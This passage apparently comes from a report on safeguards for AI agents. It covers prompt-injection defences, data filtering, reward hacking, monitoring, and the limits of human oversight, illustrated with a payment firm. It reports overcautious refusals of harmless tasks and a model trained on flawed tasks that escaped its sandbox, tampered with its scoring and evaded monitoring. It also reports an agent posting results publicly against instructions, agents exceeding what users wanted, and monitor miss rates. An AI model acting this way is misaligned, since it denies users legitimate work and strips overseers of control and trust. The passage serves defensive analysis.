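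Xu and colleagues concluded that a small model shouldn't write the program or policy that protects it. In CapLite, their alternative, the model reads only the user's request and commits to a list of actions that change something. It can then look things up, but ordinary code allows an action only if the recipient, the amount and similar details appear word for word in the request or the user has confirmed them. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. CapLite used less than a fifth as much text as CaMeL but was hardly more useful, completing 28.1% of tasks when there was no attack.

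CapLite would also be awkward for the payment firm, because the firm's agent is meant to get amounts from invoices and CapLite asks the user to confirm any amount that appears only in a document. The clerk would be back to confirming payments one at a time. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most defences of this type can't support tasks like this, in which the right next step depends on what the agent reads.

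Tracking where information comes from is also easy to get subtly wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can leak a secret through a line of a program that it skips. Suppose a variable starts as "yes" and the program changes it to "no" only if the firm's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change and never labels the variable as secret, but anyone who sees the "yes" learns that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They gave computer-checked proofs that untrusted or secret data cannot influence a program's results except in ways the labels record or someone has explicitly approved. The proofs do not rule out that someone could learn some information about a secret from whether a program finishes. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, and the agent completed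 about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does without its policies. *CaMeLoT* checks the plan before it runs, in addition to CaMeL's checks at each tool call.

These results are fairly strong evidence that engineers can establish control over the sequence of an agent's actions in advance and make it hold against almost every attack in the tests. It is much harder to settle in advance whether a particular payment is correct, because the information needed to decide often arrives with the invoice.

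### Removing dangerous material from training data

Limits on access protect against an agent only where someone has installed them. To make a model harmless wherever it runs, a developer has to change the model itself, and the earliest opportunity is when choosing the text it learns from.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering training data can keep a language model ignorant of a dangerous subject. They used fairly harmless biological knowledge as a stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Their filter first searched every training document for suspicious terms and kept the documents with fewer than two, which made up over 90% of the total. In the full two-stage version, a small trained classifier then decided which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

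O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. One model learned from unfiltered text. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training set. When the test scored each answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous subject. They showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

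The more important test was whether someone could restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps. This largely failed to restore the knowledge, whereas several hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after the main training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. Even retraining on harmless encyclopedia text quickly eroded circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

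Keeping knowledge out of a model protects only when the model has to answer from memory. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, as a web search could, the models answered well. Circuit breaking helped by impairing the models' use of the passage. No model withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage.

Filtering also seems better at removing knowledge than at removing bad tendencies. Other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents that a developer can remove, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. The payment firm couldn't rely on filtering to stop its agent from ever committing fraud, since paying the wrong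 person takes no special knowledge.

Hacking skill is harder to remove from a model than biology knowledge, because it overlaps with ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing material related to cyberattacks from both the training text and the tasks the model practised on, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model scored 81% on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material left in. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3%.

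The removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. But Moonshot aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do. The cuts met that aim, since by Moonshot's own count a rival open model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7%. Making the model safe even if a criminal used it would require much larger cuts, and Moonshot probably could not make them and still offer a leading programming model.

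### Training on feedback and written rules

Most of the good behaviour that users notice in a model comes from a later stage of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Developers can replace many of the human judgements with those of another AI system, based on a written list of principles called a constitution. They use such training to encourage many dispositions, including corrigibility, which makes a system accept being stopped.

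The method makes bad behaviour rarer if the judges can recognise good behaviour and the second model has learned their preferences correctly. Dung and Mai list both among its strong assumptions. If a clerk rates payment summaries and can't see which invoices were false, training will favour convincing summaries, whether or not they are accurate. Training may also leave a rare behaviour untouched. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which several standard safety methods, used together, failed to remove bad behaviour that researchers had tied to a hidden trigger in a model.

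A developer or customer can also write rules into the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. This is easy and takes effect at once. But the model has to interpret the rules in situations their author didn't foresee, and it receives them in the same stream of text as an attacker's instructions. For that reason, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that depend on the model to tell instructions from data.

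Results from recent models are some evidence against such an absolute prediction. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the Peters-Gill test without outside protection, which suggests that training against prompt injection has improved a great deal. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the result may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks more than the model's resistance, because some attacks succeeded against every leading model in a large study where attackers adapted their methods. The payment firm can reasonably expect a well-trained model to ignore most hidden instructions, but it cannot know which ones the model will follow, and a fraudster can keep trying.

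Safety training can also make a model less useful. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the same benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks and became overcautious.

### When the training tasks are flawed

Developers now train agents on many practice tasks that software scores automatically. A badly designed task can reward cheating, a problem researchers call reward hacking. If the payment agent's developer gave it credit whenever an invoice ended up marked "paid", the agent could score perfectly by marking invoices as paid without checking them, and training would strengthen the habit.

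Anthropic has described how often such flaws got into its own training. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs of reward hacking. By spring it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It had also sometimes scored a model's private reasoning by accident, which could teach the model to hide that reasoning. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the sets of tasks in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and put them back only after repairs. Human reviewers had at times dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks as false alarms.

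To see how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real sets of tasks that it knew a model could exploit. It then tested the model in simulated scenarios, where another AI system made up the results of every action. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems, tampered with its own scoring, and repeatedly tried to get around the monitoring so that it could cheat. In the cybersecurity scenarios, Anthropic also tested the model from before this training and several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

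The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is good evidence that the flawed tasks caused the change. It also shows that the damage went well beyond cheating on exercises, because the model became ready to attack other systems. The experiment doesn't measure how much harm a smaller share of flawed tasks does. Anthropic gave this model exploitable tasks on purpose, while its normal training mixes them with many sound ones and with tasks designed to discourage cheating. The company suspects that flaws it missed contributed to the 2026 incidents in which its models reached real systems during tests, but it had not established this when it published the account.

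A customer like the payment firm will find this kind of failure particularly hard to guard against in advance because, although it can read its own payee list, it can't inspect the vendor's practice tasks.

### Why released weights put most of the burden upstream

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers. Researchers can then examine it closely, and a firm can use it without sending its data to another company. But the developer loses nearly all the measures it could otherwise take once the model is in use. It can't monitor how people use the copies, block a dangerous request, close an account or recall the model.

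The upstream measures that remain vary in strength. Whoever downloads the model can delete written rules and retrain the model to reverse its safety training, which Manheim and Homewood class as circumventing a control. Whoever runs the copy also sets its access limits. The payment firm can apply its cap and payee list to a downloaded model as it would to any other, but a criminal will not restrict his own copy. The developer can decide only what to put into the model, what to keep out of it, and whether to publish it.

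Kimi K3 illustrates that a developer's behavioural training may offer little protection. The US standards agency NIST reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking when British and American government institutes tested it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the British institute as saying that the growing hacking ability of open models poses "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

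Data filtering looks like the best of the remaining options, but a determined group could overcome it. The retraining attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps of retraining could run thousands more, and they think the main obstacle is finding good material to retrain on. The harmless dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. Their models were also tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, over 400 times as many, and filtering may not hold up as well in a model that size, which may be able to work out much of what its developer removed.

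Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service from 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. During those twelve days, Moonshot could still have watched how people used the model and withdrawn it. Constantin notes that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so any fault Moonshot had missed by then would stay in every copy.

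## What can still be done once a system is acting?

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its power to respond to what the model does. The payment firm runs its own agent, so it can still watch the agent, stop it and correct it. How well this works depends on how quickly the firm notices a bad payment and how many good payments people have to check to find it.

### From observation to repair

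A downstream response has five steps. A person or program observes what the agent does, detects that an action may be wrong, decides what to do, intervenes, and repairs any damage. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process as a control loop in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the effects of the intervention. The paper treats repair as one kind of intervention, but separating them is useful because a firm can stop an agent at once and still be unable to get its money back.

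| Measure | Step | In the payment firm |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action takes effect | Decide, while the action waits | The clerk accepts or rejects a held payment |
| Automatic blocking | Detect, decide and intervene, all in software | A filter refuses a payment to an unfamiliar bank account |
| Pausing or shutdown | Intervene | The clerk stops payments to one supplier, or all payments |
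| Reversal | Repair | The bank recalls a transfer |
| Later review of records | Observe and detect, after the effect | The auditor compares payments with deliveries |
| Appeal by the person affected | Detect, then decide again | A supplier disputes the rejection of its invoice |
| Incident reporting | Inform people who can prevent a repeat | The firm tells the vendor that the agent misreads credit notes |

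Appeals can uncover mistakes that the other measures miss. A filter checks the payments the agent proposes, so it can't find a valid invoice that the agent ignored, but the unpaid supplier will soon complain. Appeals are much less useful for catching overpayments, since a supplier that is paid twice may keep quiet. Manheim and Homewood class appeals as a remedy, as they do correcting wrong decisions and holding someone liable for the harm. They also list reports of near misses, which in the firm's case would include a false invoice that the clerk caught by luck.

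Each step relies on the ones before it, so a fault at the first can disable all the others. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring fails if the relevant information never reaches the overseers, if they don't notice it, or if they misread it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, until April 2026, disabled the blocking of dangerous biology requests on Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback. It also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, so nothing reached the reviewers.

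Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer handle individual outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Those in the systemic layer review results in bulk and retrain or redesign the system, or change the workflow around it. Those in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might order the system to be retrained based on patients' reports.

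Suppose the payment agent treats some credit notes as invoices and so tries to pay suppliers who owe the firm money. The clerk can reject each payment but can't correct the fault. An operations manager who sees 30 rejections in a month can ask the vendor to fix it, and a compliance officer can hold the vendor to its contract if it refuses. This works only if the clerk's rejections reach the manager. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found two overseers who might each leave a problem to the other. These were exercises on paper, so they can reveal gaps in a design but don't measure how much harm the layers of oversight prevent.

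### The time condition

A downstream measure prevents lasting harm only if it finishes in time:

detection time + decision time + intervention time < time until the harm becomes irreversible

Both sides are measured from the moment the agent acts. Even if the condition is met, the overseer may still fail by choosing the wrong remedy, but no remedy can make up for not meeting it.

A firm often has hours to cancel a bank transfer. Suppose an AI agent pays a fraudster at 10 in the morning, the firm can cancel the transfer until the bank sends it at 4 in the afternoon, and the fraudster will empty his account the next day. A clerk notices the payment at 2, spends an hour reaching the real supplier by telephone, and takes ten minutes to cancel the transfer, which leaves 50 minutes to spare. If the supplier doesn't answer until the next afternoon, she will be too late unless she cancels the transfer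 first and investigates afterwards. An auditor who checks payments monthly will nearly always be too late to save this payment, but may prevent the next one.

A person has only seconds to intervene when a vehicle is driving itself. According to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026), a person parking a car checks and corrects its movement every 100 to 500 milliseconds. If the car parks itself at 5 km/h, it covers about 1.4 metres a second, so a driver who sees it rolling towards a flower bed three metres away has about two seconds to stop it. At 100 km/h, the car travels 56 metres in two seconds and still has to brake. A driver who has walked off while the car looks for a space can't detect a problem at all.

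In a four-stroke engine running at 3,000 revolutions a minute, each cylinder needs fuel every 40 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to correct a single spray. But one bad spray does almost no harm. The damage comes from thousands of them over minutes or months, which is long enough for a warning light to come on and a mechanic to fix the fault. Whether people have time to intervene therefore depends on how fast the harm builds up, and it may build up much more slowly than the machine acts.

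Some harm becomes irreversible almost at once. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes an internal test of one of its models. The model was told to share results only on the company's internal chat, but it posted a new technique on the public site of a programming contest. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record entries cited it. The consequences were minor, but a leaked password or customer list spreads in the same way.

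Firms can shorten the time people need to intervene and lengthen the time they have before harm becomes irreversible. For example, a firm can require a clerk to approve a payment before it is sent, and a held payment does no irreversible harm while she decides. However, the supplier has to wait, and a hold is useless where waiting is itself dangerous, as it would be for a car that needed permission to brake.

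A rule for what to do when people are unsure can limit how long they take to decide. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out such a rule for training and testing the company's most capable models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the activity would continue for an hour before staff paused it. The payment agent makes about 50 payments an hour, each capped at $5,000, so the firm could lose up to $250,000 in that time.

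### Correcting a process without ending it

The clerk's stop button halts every payment, so she may hesitate to press it over one odd invoice. Herrmann notes that when restarting is slow or expensive, people tend to avoid emergency stops and let a doubtful process continue. He argues for what he calls intervenability, which means that the interface lets people see what an automated system is doing, change its behaviour for a single case or a limited time, and then let it carry on.

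One of Herrmann's examples is the automatic emergency brake in trucks. A car that joins the motorway just in front of a truck can trigger unwanted braking, so some drivers switch the brake off near slip roads and then forget to switch it back on. He would give them a button that suspends the brake for a set period, after which it comes back on and signals that it has.

An intervention in this sense also differs from a permanent change to the system. Some office coffee machines have a knob that adds water to one cup without changing the standard setting. If nearly everybody turns the knob, someone should change that setting. For this reason, Herrmann wants interfaces to record each intervention and employees to note why they made it, which would produce a list of things to fix at the systemic layer.

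Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they demand. The clerk needs little effort to hold one payment until a credit note arrives, and slightly more to correct its amount. Changing a rule for a single invoice is harder because she has to anticipate the effect. Trying out a new threshold and watching what happens, or delaying a class of future payments, is harder still. Changes to several linked processes demand the most effort, such as stopping payments to a haulage company whose drivers then stop delivering. Herrmann has not tested this ranking, which he derived from a theory of how people plan their work.

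The wider proposal is untested too. Herrmann knows of isolated controls, such as the coffee knob, but of no complete intervention interface to study. Laboratory experiments are difficult because intervention is meant for exceptional problems that nobody can foresee or easily reproduce. He also expects many employees to reject an AI system's output only if their employer backs them.

Coding agents, which write and run software, already have partial versions of such measures. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that refuses a single action and tells the agent to look for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous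 human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in a similar system at OpenAI found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals.

Ending the process is still the better choice when one bad action suggests that others will follow. During its hacking tests, Anthropic now runs a program that looks for attempts by a model to break out of its test environment. When the program detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the whole task and alerts a person. The payment firm could likewise hold a single payment when the amount looks wrong, but halt all payments if the agent tries to edit its own payee list.

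### When almost every alarm is false

Detection gets harder as bad actions get rarer, even with a good monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and one action in 10,000 is bad. Out of a million actions, 100 are bad and 999,900 are good. The monitor flags 90 of the bad actions, misses the other ten, and wrongly flags 9,999 good ones. Fewer than 1% of the 10,089 alarms are real, and a person who spends two minutes on each needs about 336 hours to review them all.

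In general, if a share *p* of actions is bad, and the monitor catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones, the share of alarms that are real is

*cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, false alarms make up most of the sum. The table shows the results for the same million actions when one of the three numbers changes.

| Case | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real | Review time |
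|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
| Monitor catches 99% of bad actions | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% | 337 hours |
| Monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of good actions | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 36 hours |
| One action in 100 is bad | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 630 hours |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth of their number saves reviewers 300 hours, while catching more bad actions hardly changes their workload. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 good actions.

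The monitor is still useful despite these numbers, because checking all million actions without it would take over 33,000 hours. The payment firm would need ten years to make that many payments, so its clerk would face about four alarms a day. She would spend 34 hours a year checking them and find nine of the year's ten bad payments. That workload is manageable, but she may not stay alert when she finds a real case only every six weeks or so. A developer whose agents take a million actions a day would need more than 40 people, each reviewing alarms for eight hours a day.

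Developers deal with this by checking in stages. Anthropic's auto mode first runs a fast filter set to err on the side of flagging, then a slower check that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together flagged 0.4%. At those rates, the million actions above would produce about 4,000 false alarms instead of 85,000.

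The second stage also cleared some dangerous actions. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it raised the share of cases the system missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A similar error could occur at the payment firm if its director wrote "clear the overdue invoices" and the agent took this as permission to pay one into a new account.

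A monitor that misses some problems can be better than one that people switch off. When OpenAI trained an AI system to review its programmers' code, it accepted a modestly lower detection rate because people bypass checks that are slow or raise too many false alarms.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A blocking monitor checks an action before it runs and can stop it. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the main alternative, in which a monitoring model reads records of what agents have already done and passes suspicious cases to people. This review comes too late to prevent the action, but it can still limit harm that builds up slowly and prevent repeats.

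| | Approval by a person | Automatic blocking | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for the agent | Until somebody answers | As long as the check takes | None |
| Main cost | Attention to every action that needs approval | Computing, and retries after false alarms | Computing, storage, and attention to flagged cases |
| Can prevent | The action itself | The action itself | Repeats, and harm that builds up slowly |
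| Evidence available | The request and whatever else the person can see | The request and usually some of what led to it | The whole record, and often the consequences |

Blocking delays every action it checks, so developers use it only for actions that could do serious harm. Anthropic lets its coding agent read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, because people can review such edits through version control, software that keeps earlier versions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's approach with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. A reviewing model examined the other 720, which the user would have had to review under manual approval, and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask its user in three.

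Software handles most of the false alarms in this arrangement. A wrongly refused agent usually tries another way, which takes some computing but none of a person's time. Blocking therefore avoids much of the review work in the rare-event calculation, although nobody then looks at the 713 actions the model approved. The extra computing can be substantial. OpenAI says its newer monitoring system, which raises alerts during training and testing, adds roughly 20% to the computing it monitors.

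Automatic blocking also seems to stop more harmful actions than routine approval by people does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, while auto mode blocked 937. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The experiment is the better evidence, because users choose their own mode in real sessions and may use different modes for different work. But the testers weren't protecting their own projects, and people who know the work they are approving might do better.

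How much a blocking monitor catches depends on the test. OpenAI's reviewing model refused 99.3% of invented attacks that used planted instructions, but 90.3% of invented cases in which the agent was merely overeager. Auto mode missed 5.7% of invented data leaks and 17% of the real overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their system does not guarantee security and was not designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

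Later review doesn't slow the agent down, but developers often review only a sample. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's own risk assessment, reports that one of Anthropic's monitors read 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models used tools. After a further filter, about 50 cases a week reached human reviewers. If an agent took 50 bad actions and the monitor sampled each independently at the 0.2% rate, it would have only about a 10% chance of reading at least one. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its leading agents.

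Outsiders can't yet judge how well such reviews work. GovAI notes that Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag invented attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks get through the later filters and reach a person. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks and the filters wrongly discard a third of those, people see only 60% of attacks. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every case that employees had independently reported, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI also asks companies to publish the time between an attack and its detection. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether later review meets the time condition for any particular harm.

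People who review an agent's actions later can see how things turned out. A false invoice may look perfect on the day the agent pays it, and the best evidence of fraud may be the real supplier's reminder a month later. Reviewers can also connect actions that look harmless individually. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had seen attackers use stolen accounts against the accounts' owners, and had caught several only by comparing many requests over time. Some live monitors can now make some of these connections too. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents follows the whole sequence of actions, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

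The payment firm could decide whether to stop a payment or review it later based on how long a mistake can be reversed. It should block or hold payments to new bank accounts, since a fraudster can empty the account within a day. It can leave duplicate payments to established suppliers for the monthly audit, because it can deduct the excess from the next invoice.

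## How well do people perform as overseers?

Whenever the payment software holds a payment, the firm relies on its clerk to judge whether it is good. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people in the clerk's position often do badly. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator. The leftover tasks are mostly rare and difficult, and the operator gets little practice because the machine does the routine work.

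Checking an automatic system is also hard. A firm installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it works. The operator can't follow its calculations in real time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), quotes Bainbridge's conclusion that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

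Suppose the software holds a payment of $4,800 to the timber merchant because the bank account is new. The agent has added a note that the invoice matches the order, but a fraudster sent the invoice, and the firm ordered half as much timber.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The clerk shows it if she has the order in front of her but approves the payment anyway because of the agent's note. Psychologists call this an error of commission. It would be an error of omission if she never looked at the payment because the software had not held it.

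Loss of skill takes longer. When the clerk matched invoices to orders herself, she knew that this merchant never bills before delivery. After two years of leaving the matching to the agent, she has forgotten this. Approval fatigue sets in when people get so many requests that they stop reading them. If the first 59 requests of the morning were fine, she may approve the sixtieth without opening the invoice.

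The clerk clicks the same button in each case, but the remedies differ. Hiding the agent's note until she has decided might reduce automation bias, but it won't help if she no longer knows how to check an invoice.

### When people can overrule a machine

Many laws assume that people with the power to overrule a machine will use that power well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and official guidance. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, a rule an agency can satisfy by having an employee rubber-stamp the output. Others relied on officials' discretion or called for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people mostly can't meet them.

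People err both by trusting software too much and by overruling it when they shouldn't. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule software that estimates a defendant's risk, typically to detain people whom the software would release. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff managed to override many of their screening tool's errors.

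Green's review doesn't estimate the average size of these effects. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The table gives the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

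| Comparison | Difference (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern. The AI was 73% accurate at both. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and with the AI's advice they reached 69%, so leaving the job to the AI would have been better. People alone classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, and with advice they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

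In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. If the pattern holds, giving people the last word will reduce average accuracy in more and more jobs as AI improves. But average accuracy is a poor measure of oversight, because it usually counts all mistakes equally. A clerk who wrongly delays ten good payments and stops one $5,000 fraud makes the firm's decisions less accurate but still saves it money. Also, most of the experiments tested advice on single decisions, not agents that act over many steps.

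The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public added up numbers and played a game in which they could repay a loan. Then 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany chose 12 times between two of these people, who were presented as applicants for a job or a loan. The professionals earned more if the applicant they hired or lent to did well.

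About a third of the professionals chose without advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The participants were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without advice, they favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. But even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although always following the advice would have earned most of them more. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to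 take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. People overruled both AIs partly to suit their own preferences.

The experiment paid participants for picking strong performers, not for being fair. Overseers with an explicit duty to prevent discrimination might do better, but many real overseers have no such incentive. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI.

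### Approving what an agent does

People usually oversee an agent by approving or refusing its next action. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Some of this drop may reflect who the testers were, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. The automatic check let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those.

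People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved or refused an agent's actions one at a time. Each saw seven actions that went too far, and they refused about 60% of these. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command among routine ones. The payment clerk's work is more like the testers', because only about one payment in 10,000 is bad.

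Data from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Anthropic's users approve 97% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention to the direction of their project than to single commands, though plans may also need changing more often. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

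Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users also interrupt the agent more often, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets these changes to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble.

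The reasons for interrupting only partly support that. In 32% of cases users supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users had enough help to continue alone. People also seem to supervise agents less on harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude itself classified these cases, and Anthropic couldn't check them all by hand.

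*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a user who read it carefully couldn't make an informed decision. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

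### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that today's agents make people worse at overseeing them. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging the safety of each step, keeping track of a long plan and reading text that the agent produces faster than they can follow. They start to rely on shortcuts, as when experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. As users leave more of the thinking to the agent, they also get less practice at the thinking that oversight requires.

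Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they do not show that it has happened. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success, and some use it in training. A tired user tends to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training may favour such summaries, which give the next user less reason to look closely.

There is good evidence that attention declines within a session, but less evidence of a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, as well as programmers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. Neither measures whether people catch fewer errors after a year of overseeing an agent. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt it more often than newer users do, which is some evidence against a general loss of engagement, although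 people who reach 750 sessions are an unusual group.

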